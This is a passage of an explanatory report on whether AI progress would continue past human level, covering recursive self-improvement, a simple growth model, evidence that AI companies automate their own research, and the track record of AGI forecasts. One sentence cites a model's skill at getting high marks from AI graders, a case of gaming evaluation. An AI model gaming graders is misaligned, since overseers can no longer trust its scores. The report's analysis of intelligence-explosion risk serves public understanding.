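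There is a reasonable case for Brockman's view. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people needed. The same model also writes software, does mathematics and operates a computer, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Its jump from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that some apparent failures of intelligence are failures of memory, which engineers can fix. No individual person can do everything on the list either.

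ARC Prize itself doesn't accept the conclusion. It called Astra a step change but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and when it launched the test it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, made a similar objection on the day of the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it wrote down explicit symbolic rules for the games, an approach he had urged for years. But he said nobody knew how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. METR's judgment tests and OpenAI's own figures, both published in November, fit that prediction well.

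If human-level AI has to do nearly all mental work about as well as people do, it hasn't arrived, because today's systems fail too often at ordinary work. Brockman could still turn out to be right in hindsight if later systems reach that level by adding better memory and more training to something much like Astra.

OpenAI's charter sets a different standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In OpenAI's related test, GDPval, experts compare a model's output with that of professionals in dozens of occupations. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra do include a second version of the test, but outsiders can't repeat it because it is internal.

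## Why would progress continue past human level?

Human level isn't a natural stopping place for AI, because the brain evolved under constraints that don't apply to computers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain has to run on the energy in food. In some narrow skills, machines have kept improving after passing people. Chess programs continued to get better after Deep Blue's win in 1997, and a program on an ordinary laptop can now beat any human player.

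Some of the reasons to expect progress in machine intelligence in general to continue past human level concern speed, numbers and size, and would apply even if people kept doing all the AI research. The most disputed reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement helps produce the next.

### Speed, copies, size and shared learning

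Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second. A processor runs through several billion clock cycles a second, and signals in wires and optical cables travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A program that did the brain's work could therefore run much faster than a brain, if engineers could spread the work over enough hardware.

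Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, estimated that machines could think more than a hundred times as fast as people within fourteen years of reaching human level if computer speed doubles at least every two years, since seven doublings multiply speed by 128. This looks too high now that clock speeds have levelled off. Adding processing units makes it cheaper to run more copies or a larger model but does less to speed up a single chain of thought. Epoch AI also found a slower doubling time for graphics chips, two and a half years, which would give a factor of only about 50 over fourteen years.

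In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that a mind's speed mattered less than its quality. He called a human-like mind that merely thinks faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years. The comparison understates the value of speed, because people can already do science and a faster dog still couldn't. A scientist who did a century of work in a year would be formidable without being any cleverer.

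Copying may matter more than speed. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a person, but as Bostrom pointed out, an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. Carlsmith's central estimate is that matching the brain takes 10^15 operations a second. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each running at that speed, could run 200,000 such programs. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 840,000 people on a forty-hour week. If each program needed 10^17 operations a second, the data centre could match the hours of only 8,400 people.

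In September 2026 Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others used this point in GovAI's paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will reach tens of thousands within a year or two, and then hundreds of thousands.

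But a million copies of one model are less useful than a million different people, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Some work also has to be done in sequence. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argued that limits on working in parallel could delay runaway self-improvement even after machines do all the research.

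Computers can also be far larger than brains. Under the scaling law for language models, gains shrink as training compute grows, but nothing in the formula changes at the human level.

Machines could share what they learn, too. A surgeon can pass on skill only by teaching, which takes years for each student. A neural network's skill is in its parameters, which a developer can copy to every machine at once. If thousands of copies each practised a different job, the developer could train the next version on the records of all their work. Most current models don't learn lasting skills while people use them, so this sharing happens when the developer trains a new version.

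### Good, Vinge and Bostrom on the next step

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought that human survival depended on building one early.

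A machine that is better at research than its designers can build a better successor, but this does not guarantee that progress will speed up, because the successor may need longer to make the next improvement. If each improvement is ten times as hard as the last, and each machine is only twice as good at research as its predecessor, progress slows down.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the feedback Good described can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one round increase the capacity to make more. The feedback doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. The paper adds that AI doing a growing share of research doesn't by itself show that this feedback is under way.

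Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what would happen instead of testing each change on living animals. He thought machines could run the same kind of simulation faster still. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to produce even more intelligent successors at shorter and shorter intervals. He used "Singularity" for the point at which existing ways of predicting the future stop working.

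Vinge also said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the growing complexity of chip design, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up". Clock speeds did level off then because of heat, but total computing power kept growing. He thought teams of people and computers might reach superhuman ability before any machine did so alone. Today's AI companies, where researchers direct large numbers of agents, look more like those teams than like Good's single machine.

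Bostrom listed four consequences of human-level AI:

- People could copy artificial minds cheaply and in great numbers.
- Machines would soon pass the human level.
- Technology in other fields would advance faster, because cleverer machines would do the research.
- The machines could be independent agents with their own plans, so it would be a mistake to think of them as mere tools.

He was very confident that machines would pass people, since he expected both hardware and software to keep improving. He was much less sure about an explosion, because the easy improvements might run out and he saw no clear way to predict whether they would. His caution was justified, because machines could pass people by a wide margin at an ordinary pace.

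### A model of runaway growth

A simple equation shows what an explosion requires:

rate of improvement = k × C^r

C is the AI's capability, k sets the pace at the start, and r measures how strongly capability affects the rate of improvement. If C starts at 1, the solutions after time t are:

- r below 1: C = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1 ÷ (1 − r))
- r equal to 1: C = e^(kt)
- r above 1: C = 1 ÷ [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(1 ÷ (r − 1))

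In the last formula, the part in square brackets falls to zero when t reaches 1 ÷ [(r − 1)k], so C becomes infinite at a definite date.

Doubling times make the difference easier to see. After C has doubled, doubling it again requires twice the increase, but progress is 2^r times as fast, so each doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

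| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 48 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

With r at 0.5, capability grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With r at 1, it grows exponentially, like Moore's law. With r above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. Real machines can't become infinitely capable, so the result means progress would speed up until something outside the model stopped it, such as a shortage of electricity.

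Progress would be far less dramatic if r were only slightly above 1. At 1.1, the first ten doublings would take about seven and a half years, and the runaway date would be fifteen years away. Progress could also come in a burst that fades, if r exceeded 1 for a while and then fell.

### What r means in research

In research, r is roughly the percentage by which discovery speeds up when the technology gets 1% better. Discoveries usually make the next ones harder, because researchers find the easy ones first. But better AI can also do more of the research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome depends on whether self-improvement speeds up progress more than diminishing returns slow it down.

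Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separated the two effects. They measured the technology by its algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the training compute. In their basic model:

r = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery)

In older industries, where machines do little of the research, r is close to the direct effect alone. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that r was well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Keeping pace with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put the direct effect below 1, so an explosion would need a strong contribution from AI systems that do research.

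If AI systems speed up AI research, the strength of that feedback depends on the return to research, which can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If AI systems did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled their effective number, a return above 1 would be enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return exactly 1. They list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Combined with a yearly tripling of effort, these give returns from about 0.4 to 2.1. The published figures are therefore too uncertain to show whether full automation would keep progress accelerating.

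To analyse today's partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimated that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires those 6.5 points to make research about 2.7 times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

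The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

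Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. This is reasonable, but the margin is thin. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. But research effort may be more than tripling each year, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

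The 9% is also an average over a period when the benefit was rising. If productivity gains went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the recent rate would be about 19%. In a research note about the same work, METR (2026) called the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and said it couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Objections to an explosion

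The oldest objection is that returns diminish. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, compared machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. It called similar returns in machine design very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion. This is a strong objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a poor reason to expect progress to stop near the human level, because chess programs far surpassed human players despite diminishing returns.

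Progress can also speed up even as each new idea takes more work, if the total amount of work grows fast enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) lists writing, printing and digital networks as earlier tools that let more people build on each other's results. Human research has grown slowly because training people takes decades. Automated research could grow as fast as companies can buy chips, until the supply of chips or power limits it.

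Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast. But better researchers could choose more informative experiments or try ideas on small models first. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

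Small experiments won't help if the best ideas work only in large models, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for much past progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more computing power. Companies can buy some of it with revenue from better models. This creates another feedback loop, but a slower one, because somebody has to make the chips and supply the power.

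AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need almost no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", especially where an algorithm is already near its limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. A spurt would continue only if AI also learned to improve the stage that was limiting progress.

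Outside AI research, much work takes time however intelligent the researcher is. A doctor has to wait to see whether patients recover, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Simulations and large numbers of parallel trials can shorten some of this work. These delays affect AI research less, since most of its experiments run on computers.

That difference could produce an explosion confined to programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) challenges the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at getting high marks from AI graders is a small example of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the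 near term than a broad one. However, a narrow system might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help in every field.

The economics blog Noahpinion holds that AGI has already arrived, yet finds the world much the same apart from a huge boom in data centres. This is evidence about how quickly the economy changes, which can lag far behind what machines can do.

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He thought intelligence is always specialised for an environment, and that most human ability comes from tools, books and institutions rather than the individual brain. A cleverer brain would therefore soon be limited by its surroundings. Science is already a self-improving system, yet in his view it advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort.

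His comparison with science is the strongest part of the case because it is evidence that r has been low. But that evidence comes from a period when every researcher was human. Machines can also use the tools and books people have built up, so they don't start from an isolated brain. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) objects that counting on a plateau around the human level is anthropocentric. Even if intelligence has diminishing returns, they needn't set in at the level evolution happened to reach.

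### Is the loop already running?

AI has changed how AI companies do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later handed whole files to agents. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figures that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. Code output per person rose eightfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can easily write more code than a problem needs.

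Anthropic's measure of research is more relevant. According to GovAI, the company reported in August 2026 that AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the rise is real. A 26% share also doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster, because the remaining human work may set the pace.

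Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Recent models also do better than people on optimisation problems that people are given 8 to 40 hours to solve, but they often fail at complicated debugging. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is fairly good evidence that an intelligence explosion hasn't started, but only weak evidence against a future one.

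Ramez Naam wrote in 2014 that the singularity was further away than it appeared. Hertling (2014) replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* that how far away it is depends on a series of probabilities nobody knows precisely. In September 2026 Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, since he saw no upward trend in how well OpenAI's agents did on real research tasks. OpenAI later reported that performance had doubled on tasks of two to four hours, which fits his view less well, even if part of the doubling came from a change in the tasks.

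Observers disagree about where AI's growing role in research will lead. In its report on a July 2025 workshop, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some see it as evidence that full automation is on the way, potentially with a rapid acceleration, while others see a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

The September 2026 paper takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who signed in a personal capacity. According to GovAI's summary, preliminary evidence suggests that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that, according to the paper, these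 obstacles or hardware limits could still slow or prevent an explosion.

This is compatible with the estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15%, which describes research in which people still do much of the work. As AI takes over more of it, each improvement in the models should speed up a larger share of the research, so r could rise above 1 before automation is complete. But if experiments or a few tasks that are hard to automate become the bottleneck first, r could fall again.

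## When do people expect machines to surpass us, and how good are such forecasts?

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive range from a year that has already passed to never. Some forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but others have different machines in mind. A program that can hold a convincing conversation, one that can do AI research and one that can replace every worker might arrive decades apart, so a forecast means little unless it defines "human-level".

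### The range around 2001

Ian Pearson of British Telecom gave one of the earliest dates, predicting that AI would roughly equal people between 2015 and 2020, according to *Anything you can do*, a feature for personnel managers (Lewis, 2001). Other futurologists expected computers to match human intelligence by about 2015. Neither date came with a test that a machine would have to pass. Pearson also made a smaller prediction that is easier to check, but he was wrong that robot pets linked by radio to a smart household computer would be common by about 2010.

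Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (quoted in Armstrong and Sotala, 2012, *How We're Predicting AI*). In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with each candidate. A machine could pass this demanding test without being able to run a company or fix a tap. In 2005 Kurzweil also predicted that the "Singularity" would come in 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence.

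The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* reported in 1999 that Moravec, like Kurzweil, expected machines to become vastly more intelligent than people sometime in the next century. He expected robots to rival human intelligence only by about 2050, decades after the necessary hardware would become cheap, because they would first have to evolve through several commercial generations.

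Bostrom had the strictest definition, counting a machine as superintelligent only if it far outdid the cleverest people at almost everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with others. Companies and the scientific community didn't count, because they do many things worse than a single person. His case for superintelligence arriving in the first third of the century combined the hardware trend with his "wild guess" that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, or by 2012. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to present the case in favour, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

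Others thought it would take far longer or never happen. Penrose thought that no computer could reproduce conscious thought. Rob Kling, who organised a 1999 symposium on Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, saw little demand for general intelligence because industry wanted machines for specific, limited tasks. That was a reasonable view in 1999, but general-purpose models are now among the most sought-after products in computing. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those polled said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

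### The range today

The forecasts with the earliest dates come from people who expect AI to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's November forecasts for two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather rely on this AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is close to beyond-human AI as defined in this report. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

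AI companies also name early dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Companies may set such targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors.

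Forecasters outside the companies mostly give later dates. Metaculus, a website where the public makes and scores predictions, has one question on "weakly general" AI and another on the first general AI system. The essayist Scott Alexander gives his estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

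The largest survey is by AI Impacts, the research group that also estimated the brain's communication capacity. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026.

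| Forecast | What the machine must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | replace the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | advance AI research | March 2028 (target) |
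| Metaculus, July 2026 | pass the tests for "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | pass the tests for the first general AI | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | even odds by 2034 |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | do every task better and more cheaply than people | even odds by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
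| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | be able to automate every occupation | even odds by 2098 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The forecast date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date with even odds must be later than 2050.

### How wording changes the answer

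The two AI Impacts questions sound almost the same, but their answers are 56 years apart. One asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other asks when every occupation could be automated. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of it. "Every occupation" may make people think of priests, athletes and nannies, and "every task" of something they could give a computer.

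Respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people. Alexander, who treats this as a separate question, gives even odds that AI will be doing at least half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. A delay like that would account for only a small part of the 56 years.

The forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are about four years apart, partly because only one question requires robotics. A system can meet the "weakly general" criteria with language, mathematics and a video game. The other question also requires it to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. The gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of handling small parts more than the difficulty of thinking.

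Some AI researchers think AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and only 3.9% thought it impossible. But 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

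### Which forecasts have moved

Researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts survey have moved earlier with each round. The year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. The biggest change, twelve years, came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and then to 2098.

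These changes look less impressive next to an older survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years. Their date for a 50% chance is close to the one researchers gave in 2024, although the later survey set a higher standard for what machines must be able to do.

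The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion shifted from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, and the other authors' medians were later than his. They kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year.

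In December 2025 the forecasts moved later again. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The forecast for superintelligence moved to 2034, The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

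The November change followed a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive.

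Eli Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this at under 4%, even using the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland's median forecast for when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The group then projected the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Staff estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated gave late 2027. The group's main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's finding, gave February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. The February date also comes from a model that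 had just failed badly, and the group hasn't settled on why.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecast dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting and warned against plans that fail if progress takes longer. He also pointed out that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can change the date dramatically.

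### Twenty years away, again

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to check past forecasts. Their database had 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or, for a forecast with probabilities, the year with a 50% chance.

The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven of the predictions were for after 2100. Of the 62 predictions the study classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

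Forecasters could have a selfish reason for predicting AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

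In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found a mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts. The spreadsheet column they had used to separate the groups recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. This data therefore no longer supports their claim that experts do no better than anyone else. The correction doesn't affect the clustering of predictions, which doesn't depend on the split. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead.

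The clustering doesn't prove bias, since someone with good reasons to expect AI in about twenty years will also say twenty years. It is more worrying that people kept saying it as the decades passed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 had much better evidence than Simon, but they predicted a similar wait of 18 years.

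There are also general reasons to expect bad forecasts here. Experts do best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, but the first human-level AI can arrive only once, and no forecaster has seen it happen yet. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is progress from a lot of work and money, from insight. Grind is fairly predictable. Insight is harder to predict, and almost nobody tries to say when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasts based on hardware treat AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasts often fail to show that no new insight is needed.

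A forecaster's reputation isn't much help either. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, to be the most credible forecast of its time, yet it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field in the 1960s, was much closer to the truth. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found them surprisingly good, but they judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true, while he considered 86% correct.

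### Military forecasts did better

Military planners need forecasts that reach twenty or thirty years ahead, because major weapons take about two decades to develop. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, thought such forecasts deserved more respect than they get. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), he describes how he and a co-author collected predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten experienced military technologists then judged whether the predictions had come true.

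On average, the judges rated the predictions 76% true. The figure was 87% for information technologies such as sensors, electronic warfare and command and control, but 65% for physical ones such as vehicles and armour. The overall score rose to 89% when it included predictions that hadn't come true but had proved promising and made significant progress.

These are good results for such long forecasts, though the method made it easy for a forecast to count as correct. For example, a prediction that some tank shells will be laser-guided comes true if one army fields one type. Armies also fund the weapons their planners predict, which helps the predictions come true. Kott's article doesn't score a simple alternative, such as assuming that every device already in the laboratory will reach the field, so it is hard to tell how much skill the forecasters had.

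Kott also found that weapons' performance could be easier to forecast than the inventions behind it. He measured the energy per second that everything from medieval archers to modern tanks could direct at a target, per unit of weight. This figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. New inventions kept the trend going, each taking over as its predecessor levelled off. Moravec made the same argument about computers.

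Van Joolen's 2000 paper was about the battlefields of 2020, so it is the same kind of forecast. But unlike most of the weapons in such forecasts, his thinking machine was not an improvement on something engineers already understood, so Kott's 76% shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in a date for it.

### When experts expected too little

Recent errors have often come from expecting progress to be too slow. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later.

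Forecasters made similar mistakes in formal predictions about language models. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best model would solve about 13% of MATH, a set of school competition problems, by June 2022. The best model solved 50%, a score they hadn't expected until about 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

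People who follow AI closely have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from just under five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. METR's estimate was already 12 hours in February, though with very wide uncertainty. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and, soon after, Opus 4.6 both beat one researcher's expectations. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

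But most of these surprises concern tests with clear answers, and forecasts about effects outside the tests have been less consistent. An earlier check of *AI 2027* found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. According to a discussion at Second Thoughts, this score mostly reflected measures like benchmarks and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland and colleagues now put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Either research accelerated very suddenly or nobody can yet measure the speed-up well.

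### Which forecasts have earned trust

Forecasts of hardware trends have the best record, and the worst misses by the forecasters of 2000 came from assuming an unusually fast doubling time. Armstrong and Sotala tested Moore's law by imagining that history had gone somewhat differently, a test few other forecasts about AI would pass. They concluded that the law would have held in almost any history with a market economy and no great catastrophe.

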